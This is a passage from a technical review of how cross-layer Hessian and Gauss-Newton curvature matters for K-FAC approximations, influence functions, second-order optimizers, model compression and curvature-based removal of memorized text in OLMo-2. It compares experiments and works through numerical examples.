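Hong and colleagues turn the Hessian into K-FAC one approximation at a time and measure how much each one degrades the result. Their networks classify 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits from the Digits dataset, which has 1,617 training images in their split. With eight hidden layers of 16 units, a network has about 3,000 parameters, few enough to compute and invert the whole Hessian. They replace the Hessian with the GGN, drop its cross-layer blocks, and then approximate the remaining blocks in two Kronecker steps, first with EK-FAC and then with K-FAC.

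Influence functions need the inverse Hessian, so the error measure tests the inverse. Hong and colleagues multiply the gradient v of a training example by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian. An exact inverse would return v. The error is

‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖²

averaged over the training gradients, where Ĥ is the approximation. To avoid dividing by nearly zero, they ignore eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in size.

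They measure the quality of the influence scores separately, with the linear data-modelling score (LDS):

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data. Train 50 networks on each subset with different random seeds, and average their results on a test image.
2. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
3. Rank the subsets by predicted result and by actual result, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. Average this over the test images.

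An LDS of 1 means the influence scores rank all the subsets correctly. Each network configuration takes 5,000 training runs, which is why the networks are small.

The table gives each step's share of the total increase in error and total loss in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC. It combines the two Kronecker steps, and replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounts for the rest.

| Hidden layers | Width | Epochs | Dropping cross-layer blocks: error | Dropping cross-layer blocks: LDS | Kronecker steps: error | Kronecker steps: LDS |
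|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 6.6% | 8.8% | 93.3% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 9.2% | 25.0% | 90.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 | 16 | 100 | 12.6% | 26.3% | 84.9% | 54.4% |
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 6.7% | 13.1% | 89.8% | 15.3% |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.0% | 91.7% | 47.9% |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 19.9% | 47.3% | 78.8% | 40.9% |
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 21.6% | 25.4% | 74.6% | 56.0% |
| 1 | 128 | 100 | 19.9% | 42.8% | 70.9% | 42.7% |

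In every configuration, the Kronecker steps cause most of the error, and the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC is usually the worse of the two.

Dropping the cross-layer blocks accounts for a larger share of the loss in LDS than of the error. In the deepest network after 1,000 epochs, it causes 8% of the error but 47% of the loss in LDS, almost as much as both Kronecker steps together. The error measure may explain much of this gap, because it penalizes underestimated curvature far more than overestimated curvature. If the true curvature along some direction is 0.1 and the approximation gives 0.001, the inverse is 100 times too large and the direction contributes (100 − 1)² = 9,801 to the error. If the approximation gives 10, the inverse is 100 times too small and the direction contributes only 0.98. A few badly underestimated eigenvalues can therefore dominate the average error, but the LDS compares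 rankings, so they need not lower it in proportion.

Hong and colleagues describe the 47% in percentage points of LDS, but each set of shares adds up to 100%, so it is a share of the total loss and not a drop in the score. That total was small after 1,000 epochs, when the methods' scores had moved close together. The shares also vary irregularly with width (47%, 25% and 43%), and after 10 epochs EK-FAC scored slightly better than the exact blocks it approximates. Both are signs of noise, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge wide uncertainty for deep networks and for short training.

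At a width of 16, the error share of the cross-layer blocks rises from 6.6% with one hidden layer to 12.6% with eight. With one hidden layer and a width of 32 or more, the share is about 20%, so the 6.6% figure is not typical of shallow networks.

Hong and colleagues also measured the cross-layer blocks directly, dividing the norm of everything outside the GGN's diagonal blocks by the norm of the whole GGN. This ratio is the GGN counterpart of the relative error in the masked-probe test. It fell slightly during training and rose strongly with depth. Some of the rise comes from having more blocks. A network with one hidden layer has two weight matrices, so by the 1/n rule the ratio can't exceed 0.71. With eight hidden layers, the limit is 0.94.

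In both experiments, then, cross-layer blocks matter more as networks get deeper. The 12.6% is a share of K-FAC's error in inverting the Hessian, not of the matrix itself, so cross-layer blocks could still hold most of the matrix's norm. Neither figure carries over to a language model, because the networks in these experiments have no attention, embeddings or weights shared between positions. Hong and colleagues also did not use damping, whereas Grosse and colleagues did for their influence scores.

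### Training without cross-layer curvature

Abreu and colleagues ask how much faster a language model could train if its optimizer used the exact GGN. They train models of 45 and 150 million parameters, built like LLaMA, on web text. The ideal update is −G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss and G is the GGN. They approximate it without ever forming G:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, and the loss with its second-order expansion.
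2. Minimize this simplified loss with Muon, an ordinary optimizer, over many small batches. The exact minimum would be at θ − G⁻¹g.
3. Try several fractions of the resulting update on the true network and keep the best one. This is called a line search.

The layerwise version takes the linear approximation in one layer's weights at a time and holds all the others fixed. The simplified loss for a layer then involves only that layer's diagonal block of the GGN. The method solves for each layer separately, merges the results into one update and runs a line search on it. Unlike K-FAC, it keeps every interaction within a layer, so it isolates the effect of dropping the cross-layer blocks.

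They compared the 150-million-parameter models by the number of updates needed to bring the loss down to 3.25. The last column multiplies the steps by the batch size:

| Method | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 | 240 million | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 78 | 120 million | 9.4 billion |
| SOAP | 292 | 240 million | 70 billion |

SOAP, a practical optimizer, also works layer by layer and uses a Kronecker-factored approximation within each layer. Moving from SOAP to layerwise Gauss-Newton saves 214 steps, and adding the cross-layer blocks saves another 24, so about 90% of the improvement requires no cross-layer curvature. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that the Kronecker steps cause most of K-FAC's error, although SOAP also differs from Gauss-Newton in other ways.

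The layerwise method took 78 steps, 44% more than the 54 for full Gauss-Newton, so the abstract's phrase "nearly matches" does not describe the step counts. It fits another experiment better, in which every model trained on 3 billion tokens and the layerwise version reached a similar loss at batch sizes of up to 40 million tokens.

Other choices also affect the 44%. The layerwise run used half as many tokens per step, which may have increased the number of steps it needed, though it used fewer tokens overall than the full method. Abreu and colleagues copied its settings from the best full Gauss-Newton run instead of tuning them. The smaller batches and untuned settings would both make the cross-layer blocks look more useful than they are. But a better solver might widen the gap, because Muon only approximates the minimum in step 2, and Abreu and colleagues suspect that their updates are not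 exact Gauss-Newton updates.

*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026), a paper on a practical optimizer, cites these experiments as evidence that accurate layerwise curvature is a strong guide for optimization. That is a fair summary, but it concerns the usefulness of the diagonal blocks, not the size of the cross-layer blocks.

Zhang and colleagues had gone further in 2017 and found that dropping cross-block terms improved training. On an image autoencoder, a small recurrent network and an image classifier, a block-diagonal GGN reached better results in fewer updates than the full GGN. However, they computed each update with an iterative solver that they stopped early, after at most 30 or 100 matrix-vector products. Such a solver gets closer to the answer when the problem is split into smaller ones, and each smaller problem was allowed as many products as the whole. They also used only two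 or three blocks per network. The autoencoder's encoder was a single block, for example, so all the interactions between its layers remained. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of stopping a solver early than about the cross-layer blocks of a GGN.

### Compressing two kinds of layer at once

A more direct way to detect an interaction is to change two sets of weights separately and then together. Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, do this by compressing language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They round the weights of one type of matrix to 4 bits, or set half of them to zero, in all but the first and last three transformer blocks. They then compress pairs of types together, such as the value matrices and the first feed-forward matrices.

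For two types P and Q, the separate increases in perplexity are subtracted from the joint increase. If the loss were exactly quadratic and the measurements were of the loss itself, the gradient terms and the diagonal-block terms would cancel, leaving δ_PᵀH_PQδ_Q, where δ_P and δ_Q are the changes to the weights. This is the contribution of the Hessian blocks that pair the two types.

Yusupov and colleagues report excess damage, measured in perplexity, for pairs that are strongly coupled in their approximation to the Fisher matrix. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so there can be an excess in perplexity even when there is none in the loss. Suppose the perplexity is 20 and each compression alone raises the loss by 0.5, which raises perplexity by 13.0. If the two effects on the loss add up, both compressions together raise perplexity by 34.4, which is 8.4 more than the sum of their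 separate effects. The most damaging types will therefore appear to interact even if they don't. Calculating the excess from the loss instead would remove this problem.

Their curvature estimate is also rough because it uses the empirical Fisher. In an 8,000-parameter network, where they could compute the true Hessian, the empirical Fisher accounted for 42% of the Hessian's squared norm. However, the experiment tests changes of a practical size, which neither random probes nor curvature at a single point can do.

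### Large blocks that an optimizer can ignore

Cross-layer blocks can hold most of the Hessian's norm and still be unnecessary for training, as in this simple network. Suppose 12 layers with one weight each add their contributions to a single output, f = w₁ + … + w₁₂, and the loss is half the squared error. Every entry of the Hessian is then 1. Of its 144 entries, 132 lie off the diagonal, so the cross-layer blocks hold 92% of the squared norm.

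Suppose the output is too high by 1. A layerwise method calculates each layer's update as if the other layers were fixed, so it lowers every layer's weight by 1. Together, these changes would lower the output by 12. A line search that tries one twelfth of the combined update corrects the output exactly and gives the same update as full Gauss-Newton, so the step length alone makes up for all the missing blocks here.

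Something similar probably happens in the language models. To keep training stable, Abreu and colleagues had to let the layerwise line search try fractions as small as about 1/23 of the proposed update, instead of 1/4. One would expect this if the layers' separate updates overlap. Real layers reinforce each other more in some directions than in others, so a single step length cannot correct for the overlap in every direction, which may account for some of the extra steps.

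A line search does not help someone who wants to use the curvature to find mechanisms. In the 12-layer network, the true curvature is 12 along the direction in which all the weights rise equally, and 0 along the 11 directions perpendicular to it. Without the cross-layer blocks, the curvature is 1 in every direction, so a ranking by curvature would show 12 equally important directions, one for each layer, instead of one direction shared by all the layers. Good results in training are therefore weak evidence that a block-diagonal approximation is safe for interpretability.

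Layers that work in parallel, like these 12, also produce large cross-layer blocks, so large blocks do not imply circuits either. The masked-probe test sums the squares of all interactions between layers, whatever their source.

Relative error would also be a poor test of whether an approximation preserves a single circuit. In Abreu and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model, an attention head has about 147,000 weights, or 0.1% of the total. The block of cross terms between two heads contains about a millionth of the Hessian's entries. Unless those entries were exceptionally large, removing them would barely change the relative error, even if the two heads formed the model's induction circuit. Training speed and influence scores have the same limitation, since both depend on the combined effect of all the weights.

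A masked probe could also measure the coupling between two individual heads, such as a previous-token head and an induction head. The probe would be zero outside the previous-token head, and the result would be read only at the induction head's weights. The text would need to contain repeated names so that the circuit is active, and pairs of heads that do not compose would serve as a comparison. Granziol and Juarev's software could calculate these Hessian-vector products with the same compute as those for whole layers, but numerical noise would need even closer attention because the probe would cover so few weights.

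## Per-matrix curvature in use: memorization and reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model

Although K-FAC has no cross-layer blocks, Merullo and colleagues used it directly to separate the weights that a language model needs to reproduce memorized text from those it needs for more general tasks. They chose OLMo-2 7B because its training data are public, so they could search them for passages that the model had memorized.

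### Deleting low-curvature components

The feed-forward part of each OLMo-2 layer has three weight matrices. The gate and up matrices both read from the residual stream, and the layer multiplies their outputs neuron by neuron after applying an activation function to the gate's output. The down matrix writes the result back. The edit changes a matrix W in four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text, in sequences of 512, and compute K-FAC's factors A and G.
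2. Find the eigenvectors uⱼ of A and vᵢ of G, and compute the coefficients cᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀWuⱼ. W is then the sum of the rank-one components cᵢⱼvᵢuⱼᵀ.
3. Rank the components by K-FAC's estimate of their curvature. Keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total.
4. Set the other coefficients to zero and rebuild W.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25. These six matrices hold about 270 million weights, or 4% of the model.

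The ranking inherits K-FAC's errors. In the French and English example, K-FAC's curvature estimates were higher for both unused weights than for the English weight. An edit that kept 70% of the estimated curvature would keep the French weight and both unused weights, and delete the English weight. With the exact curvatures, the same edit would keep both the French and English weights.

The ranking also ignores the size of the coefficients. To second order, and leaving out the gradient and interactions, deleting a component raises the loss by half its curvature times its squared coefficient. Deleting a component with a curvature of 0.1 and a coefficient of 10 would therefore add 5 to the loss, while deleting one with a curvature of 1 and a coefficient of 1 would add only 0.5. The edit would delete the first component sooner because its curvature is lower. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*,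 a software project for reproducing the edit on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, proposes ranking components by curvature times squared coefficient. It lists only expected results taken from the original paper, so it isn't a replication.

### Sharp on one example, flat on average

A memorized passage has sharp curvature because a small change to the weights that store it can make the model recite it incorrectly. Averaging over a large corpus dilutes this curvature, since few other passages depend on the same weights. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, therefore associates low average curvature with rarely used patterns in general. A little-known fact or an uncommon type of calculation could have low average curvature for the same reason as a memorized passage.

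Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, measured how many examples contribute to each eigenvector. If cᵢ is the curvature of example i along the eigenvector and there are n examples, their participation ratio is

(Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²)

The ratio is 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added 500 images of random noise with random labels. The network could learn the random labels only by memorizing them. In the first layer, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top eigenvectors to the bottom ones. Photographs contributed most at the top of the spectrum and noise images most at the bottom, as the dilution argument predicts.

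In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels instead. Mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout the first layer's spectrum. Dilution therefore explains the memorized noise images better than the memorized wrong labels, perhaps because a mislabelled photograph still contains the features of its true class.

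Even the noise images had partly overlapping directions. Removing the nine sharpest directions of a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%.

### Recitation before and after the edit

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the training data. After the first 64 tokens of each passage, the model's top prediction was correct for all of the next 48. They used half to choose the edit's settings and the other half to test it. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations that they had not used to choose the settings. The model could complete the last eight tokens of each quotation exactly.

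| | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, learns which individual weights to switch off to raise the loss on a list of known memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. It worked on passages like those in its list but left most of the quotations intact. The K-FAC edit suppressed far more of the text that was not on the list.

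The K-FAC edit's two recitation scores are hard to compare, because a training passage counts as recited only if all 48 tokens are right, while a quotation needs only eight. If the model's chance of getting each token right were independent of the others, the 3.4% score on training passages would correspond to a 93% chance per token, and the 16.1% score on quotations to an 80% chance. The higher score on quotations therefore does not show that they were harder to suppress.

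The edit did not completely erase the memorized text. In a stress test that varied the position of the prompt, the average length of exactly recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

The most important comparison is with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which also writes W as a sum of rank-one components but orders them by how much they contribute to W's entries. It uses no text, gradients or curvature. Deleting the smallest components suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC did, with slightly lower perplexity. The gap between 3.4% and 3.0% (17 and 15 passages out of 500) could be due to chance, as could the gap between 16.1% and 17.5% on the quotations.

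The comparison is not a clean test of the two ways of decomposing a matrix, because the SVD edit changed layer 21 instead of layers 23 to 25. Some results favour K-FAC. When Merullo and colleagues counted completions with at least three quarters of the tokens right, the model still recited 23.8% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 30.4% after the SVD edit. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, exact recitation of quotations was 27.7% with K-FAC and 39.6% with SVD, again at similar perplexity. The main result for the 7-billion-parameter model is still weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memorization.

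Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD might work because it happens to reproduce part of K-FAC's basis. If W responds most strongly to the input directions with the largest activations, its top singular vectors will resemble the top eigenvectors of A. They did not test this alignment.

Merullo and colleagues needed examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit. They tried single layers and combinations of up to three, keeping between 60% and 90% of the curvature, and judged the results on half of the memorized passages. Computing the factors A and G doesn't require such examples, so Goodfire hopes that future versions can choose the layers from those statistics alone. Goodfire also describes the method as "not yet mature" and sometimes heavy-handed.

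### Activations and image classifiers

K-FAC did better than SVD in two other tests. In the first, which involved no editing, Merullo and colleagues grouped the input directions of each matrix into bands, from high to low curvature, and measured how strongly memorized and ordinary text activated each band. At layer 22, the bottom half was 23.1% more active on memorized text, and the top tenth was 26% more active on ordinary text. The bands in between followed the same order. SVD's singular vectors also separated the two kinds of text in a few places, including the last layer, but their bands were not consistently in order.

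However, this test used only the eigenvectors of A, whose top ones are by definition the directions in which ordinary text has the largest activations. Any unusual text would probably have smaller activations in those directions. Many of the memorized passages are unusual, such as lists of permitted HTML tags and tables of Spanish verb forms. Comparing these passages with equally unusual text that the model had not memorized would show whether memorization itself reduces the activations.

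The second test used vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. Merullo and colleagues trained one with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. They then edited the first and last feed-forward blocks using each method:

| | Random labels recalled | True labels recovered | Accuracy on new images |
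|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Both edits changed the same blocks and removed the same amount of memorization, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the language model. The K-FAC edit preserved more of the useful computation. A model trained on the original labels reached 77.2% accuracy on new images, and the K-FAC edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

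The separation between memorized and ordinary images was generally sharper in models trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. K-FAC may therefore separate memorization well in some models and poorly in others, even if they have the same architecture.

### Reasoning, facts and arithmetic

The edit also affected benchmarks that do not test word-for-word recitation. Merullo and colleagues report how much of the original OLMo-2 7B's accuracy remained on each type of task:

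| Task | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. One problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The original and edited models both worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep and set up the correct addition, but the original model answered 260 and the edited one answered 220. Merullo and colleagues note that the two models' responses are not always this similar.

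Other results suggest a specific problem with calculation. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. General damage probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did but still scored 61.0% on GSM8K.

The model may have memorized sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that it uses on few texts. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and average curvature can't distinguish them because either would produce low curvature. One could test this by recomputing A and G on text that is mostly arithmetic and repeating the edit. If the model could still do arithmetic afterward, the low curvature of arithmetic must have come from its rarity in the original sample.

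Rarity also seems to matter for facts. Accuracy on relatively common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few percentage points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. This fits the dilution argument, although Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by an indirect measure of frequency from an earlier OLMo model.

The retention ranges make the groups of tasks look more distinct than they are. They omit multistep arithmetic, which retained only 40% of its accuracy, and object counting, which retained 63%. Dividing by the original accuracy also understates losses on tasks where guessing scores well. For example, accuracy on a yes-or-no test of whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point fell from 70.8% to 62.4%, which is 88% of the original accuracy but only 60% of the original margin over guessing.

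The evidence for improved logical reasoning is weak. Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, which is 12 more correct answers out of 250. Merullo and colleagues give "False or not (True) and False" as an example of improvement. The edited model reaches the correct answer, false, despite making two mistakes. It groups "or" before "and", and it evaluates "False or not (True)" as true.

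The edit may have preserved performance on open-book questions because it left every attention weight unchanged, and attention heads copy information from the prompt. Applying the same edit to attention matrices would test whether open-book answers depend on high-curvature weights. The benchmark tables also have no results for the SVD edit, so they don't show whether ranking components by curvature is what preserves reasoning while harming arithmetic.

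### Later experiments

No one appears to have independently replicated the language-model edit yet. The closest follow-up is by Bernstein and colleagues, who computed the exact Fisher block for each layer of much smaller networks. This removes the error from K-FAC's Kronecker approximation but still drops the cross-layer blocks.

In the classifier that had memorized noise images, keeping only the first layer's top 45 or so eigenvectors left accuracy on photographs near its maximum but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, keeping more eigenvectors raised accuracy on both kinds of image together, so no cutoff could separate them. The need to choose the right layers therefore isn't only a result of K-FAC's approximations.

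The separation also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. Bernstein and colleagues edited all the layers of the classifier trained with some wrong labels. They could separate memorized labels from general performance when they computed the matrix on correctly labelled images alone, but not on a sample of the full training set, in which 10% of the labels were wrong. K-FAC's success in OLMo-2 may similarly depend on memorized passages being a small part of the 20 million tokens.

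They also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to do this for new rules, then got worse at it as they memorized the rules in their training set. In one of the three feed-forward blocks, keeping only the top eigenvectors recovered about half the lost performance on new rules. Making the same edit to any other feed-forward or attention block reduced performance.

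Low-curvature directions can also hold new information. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) trained Llama 3 8B on 3,000 new facts but removed the high-curvature part of every update. It estimated the curvature with K-FAC on Wikipedia text and changed the down matrices of five layers. Across three sets of facts, GSM8K accuracy was between 74.0% and 76.5% after training, compared with 73.5% before. Standard fine-tuning on the same facts reduced it to between 18% and 59%.

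This doesn't contradict the loss of arithmetic in OLMo-2. Ikram and colleagues added changes along flat directions, whereas Merullo and colleagues deleted the weights' existing components along them. Low curvature means only that small changes have little effect on the average loss. Deleting a component with a large coefficient is a large change, so it can remove something the model uses.

Ikram and colleagues also compared several curvature matrices on a small image classifier. The goal was to train it to recognize clothing while preserving its ability to recognize handwritten digits. K-FAC and EK-FAC preserved that ability nearly as well as the exact GGN, which was close to the full Hessian. A block-diagonal approximation was therefore good enough for this purpose, at least in a small network.

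### Components that may work together

The K-FAC edit separated recitation and arithmetic from most other tasks without using any cross-layer block, so block-diagonal curvature keeps some functional structure. But the ranking scores each component separately, and Merullo and colleagues did not examine which components depend on each other. They deleted large groups of components at once and did not trace how any particular set produced a recitation or a sum.

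Within a layer, K-FAC gives the gate and up matrices separate blocks, although the layer multiplies their outputs. If reciting a memorized passage depends on one component from each matrix, deleting either could stop the recitation, and deleting the other as well would add little. The ranking doesn't account for this interaction. Recitation could also depend on a sequence of components across many layers, in which case interrupting it at layers 23 to 25 would suppress recitation wherever the passage is stored. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores correlations between layers, which may contribute to memorization.

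A researcher could use the edit itself to measure such interactions, much as Yusupov and colleagues compared separate and joint compression. The researcher could delete the low-curvature components from layer 23 alone, from layer 24 alone and then from both, and record the loss on memorized passages each time. Repeating this with smaller groups of components could narrow any interaction down to particular pairs.

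## Methods that keep cross-layer curvature

Block-tridiagonal K-FAC, two-level K-FAC and ASTRA (a solver for influence functions) restore some of the cross-layer curvature that K-FAC and EK-FAC drop. Each returns the product of the inverse curvature matrix and a gradient, which is the vector that optimizers and influence functions use. Interactions between layers affect this vector but can't be recovered from it. A reduced Hessian, which measures curvature among a limited set of chosen directions, gives them directly.

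### Linking adjacent layers

Martens and Grosse defended the block-diagonal form by arguing that a layer's own gradients are the best predictors of one another. They expected the next-best predictors to be the gradients of the layers just before and after it, since a network computes its gradients by passing information from one layer to the next. They therefore also developed a version in which the inverse has nonzero blocks for each layer with itself and with its two neighbours:

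1. For each pair of adjacent layers, average the products of their activations and, separately, the products of their gradients. The Kronecker product of these two averages approximates the cross-layer block.
2. Use the blocks to predict each layer's gradient linearly from that of the layer above it.
3. Build the inverse from these predictions and the variance they leave unexplained.

No step forms a matrix larger than the factors. The extra factors at most double the memory, so the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 would need up to about 140 GB instead of 70.

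The curvature matrix still has nonzero blocks between distant layers, but the method infers them from the blocks within layers and between adjacent layers. For example, it approximates the block of the Fisher matrix F between layers 1 and 3 as F₁₂F₂₂⁻¹F₂₃. In the small digit classifier, with about 6,600 parameters, the inferred blocks were very close to those computed directly from K-FAC's Kronecker products. The method's inverse was also clearly more accurate than the block-diagonal inverse, even within the diagonal blocks.

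That classifier is a plain stack of layers, whereas a transformer's layers all write to one residual stream. Suppose each layer has a single weight, every gradient has variance 1, and every pair of gradients has correlation 0.5 because all the layers affect the same outputs. The chain gives the correct correlation of 0.5 for neighbouring layers, but 0.25 for layers two apart and 0.001 for layers ten apart.

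A previous-token head in layer 2 can write information to the residual stream that an induction head in layer 10 reads almost unchanged, even though the stream changes one layer at a time. The chain captures the coupling between these heads only to the extent that the gradients of layers 3 to 9 predict it. A chain also needs an order, but the query, key and value matrices of one layer operate in parallel. Adjacency therefore looks like a poor assumption for transformers, although computing the inverse for a very small one would settle the question.

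Martens and Grosse's training benchmarks were image autoencoders, so they did not test attention or a residual stream. Later work mostly adopted the block-diagonal version, which lets separate GPUs invert different blocks.

### A coarse correction for all pairs of layers

*Two-Level K-FAC Preconditioning for Deep Learning* (Tselepidis, Kohler and Orvieto, 2020) represents the curvature between each pair of layers with a single number. The idea comes from methods that solve physical equations on a large domain by solving them separately on many small regions, then adding a coarse solution that connects the regions.

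The method summarizes the curvature between two layers as one number, the sum of all the entries in their cross-layer block, as approximated by K-FAC. A network with L layers gives an L × L matrix, which is easy to invert. The method sums the gradient within each layer, multiplies the vector of L sums by the inverse of this matrix, and shifts every weight in a layer by that layer's entry in the result. It adds this shift to the ordinary K-FAC update.

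The correction clearly sped up training of a linear network with 64 layers of ten neurons each. On ResNet-110, an image classifier, its advantage over K-FAC was much smaller.

Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Comparison of Two-Level KFAC Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, point out that adding the two updates counts the same curvature twice. Take one weight with a curvature of 4 and a gradient of 8, so that the right update has size 2. K-FAC already gives 2, and the coarse correction adds another 2. Koroko and colleagues instead correct only the part of the gradient that K-FAC's update x fails to account for. If the columns of U are the coarse directions and g is the gradient, their update is

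x + U(UᵀFU)⁻¹Uᵀ(g − Fx)

In the one-weight example, g − Fx is 8 − 4 × 2 = 0, so the correction is zero. They compute UᵀFU from the exact Fisher matrix and try several sets of directions, one or two per layer. One set, also used by Tselepidis and colleagues, moves all the weights of a layer equally. Another uses the K-FAC eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue in each layer.

None of these choices helped much. On three autoencoders, each trained with three batch sizes, the training curves coincided with K-FAC's. Three convolutional image classifiers, the largest of them ResNet-34 with about 21 million parameters, also showed no significant gain. Only deep linear networks trained faster, and only slightly. Yet Koroko and colleagues confirmed on four of the networks that the corrected updates were closer to the exact natural gradient, the update that uses the true inverse.

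They conclude that the cross-layer blocks can be safely discarded. For optimization, their evidence is hard to reconcile with the language-model experiments of Abreu and colleagues, in which full Gauss-Newton needed fewer steps than the layerwise version. A correction with one or two numbers per layer also restores very little of the cross-layer curvature, because in a layer with a million weights it covers only one or two directions out of a million.

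The entries of the L × L matrix of Tselepidis and colleagues are sums in which positive and negative interactions can cancel, so the matrix does not reliably show which layers interact. For example, a block with rows (5, −5) and (−5, 5) would appear as 0.

### EK-FAC inside an exact solver

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, use EK-FAC to speed up a solver that works with products of the whole GGN. Influence functions need the vector x that satisfies (G + λI)x = v, where G is the GGN, λ the damping and v a gradient. Their method, ASTRA, repeats the update

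x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − v]

where P is the EK-FAC approximation and α is a step size. The expression in square brackets is the amount by which the current x fails to satisfy the equation. ASTRA computes it with a GGN-vector product on a small batch of data, so it includes every cross-layer block. EK-FAC only decides how to change x in response.

The updates stop changing x only when the bracket is zero. At that point, x solves the equation with the full GGN, including the blocks missing from P. A poor P makes the solver slower, or unstable if α is too large, but does not change the solution.

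The GGN of the two-weight network, with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), makes this concrete. Let λ = 1, v = (2, 1) and α = 1, and let P keep only the diagonal entries 4 and 1. Starting from x = (0, 0), the updates give:

| Updates | x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400, 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.200, 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.360, 0.300 |
| 11 | 0.334, 0.170 |
| Exact solution | 0.333, 0.167 |

The first update gives the block-diagonal answer, which is three times too large for the second weight. Similarly, ASTRA's first step from zero with α = 1 reproduces the EK-FAC influence score, and further steps improve on it. Martens and Grosse made a similar observation about training in 2015, noting that K-FAC with a rescaled step amounts to one iteration of a longer exact solve.

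Strong coupling between layers requires a smaller α. In the network that adds up 12 one-weight layers, the block-diagonal matrix underestimates the sharpest curvature by a factor of 12, so without damping the updates diverge unless α is below 1/6. Wang and colleagues found that α = 0.01 worked best in all four settings where they plotted the solver's progress. Noise from the small batches is probably another reason the best value was so low.

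ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 updates, while solvers without EK-FAC can take thousands. Each update requires one GGN-vector product on a small batch. ASTRA has to be run separately for each query, but the EK-FAC factors are the same for all queries.

Wang and colleagues measured attribution quality with the same linear data-modelling score (LDS) as Hong and colleagues. ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost all their settings. It reached about 0.5 in many of them, and often 0.6 when they averaged influence scores over several trained copies of the model. The largest improvement was on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, where the score with averaging rose from 0.25 to 0.6. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, and they fine-tuned 1,000 copies of it to obtain the actual results.

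It is unknown how much of the gain comes from the cross-layer blocks, because the exact products also correct EK-FAC's errors within each layer. Wang and colleagues attribute the large improvement on ResNet-9 to extra assumptions that EK-FAC makes for convolutional layers. Hong and colleagues' experiments on small classifiers suggest that the cross-layer blocks account for some of the rest. One could measure the cross-layer contribution by running the same solver with products that keep only each layer's own block.

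ASTRA's accuracy also depends on flat directions, which a search for shared mechanisms would rank last. On two image datasets, Wang and colleagues restricted the solution to EK-FAC eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower when they kept only the sharp directions. Inverting the curvature matrix magnifies flat directions, so a method can estimate influence well and still provide little information about the sharpest curvature.

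In the same analysis, Wang and colleagues show that stopping the basic iteration behind the LiSSA solver after J updates is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With α = 0.1 and 200 updates, this adds 0.05, which is 500 times the damping of 0.0001 in their eigenvector experiment. This extra damping could have hidden the benefit of LiSSA's cross-layer blocks in the comparison by Grosse and colleagues.

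### A reduced Hessian

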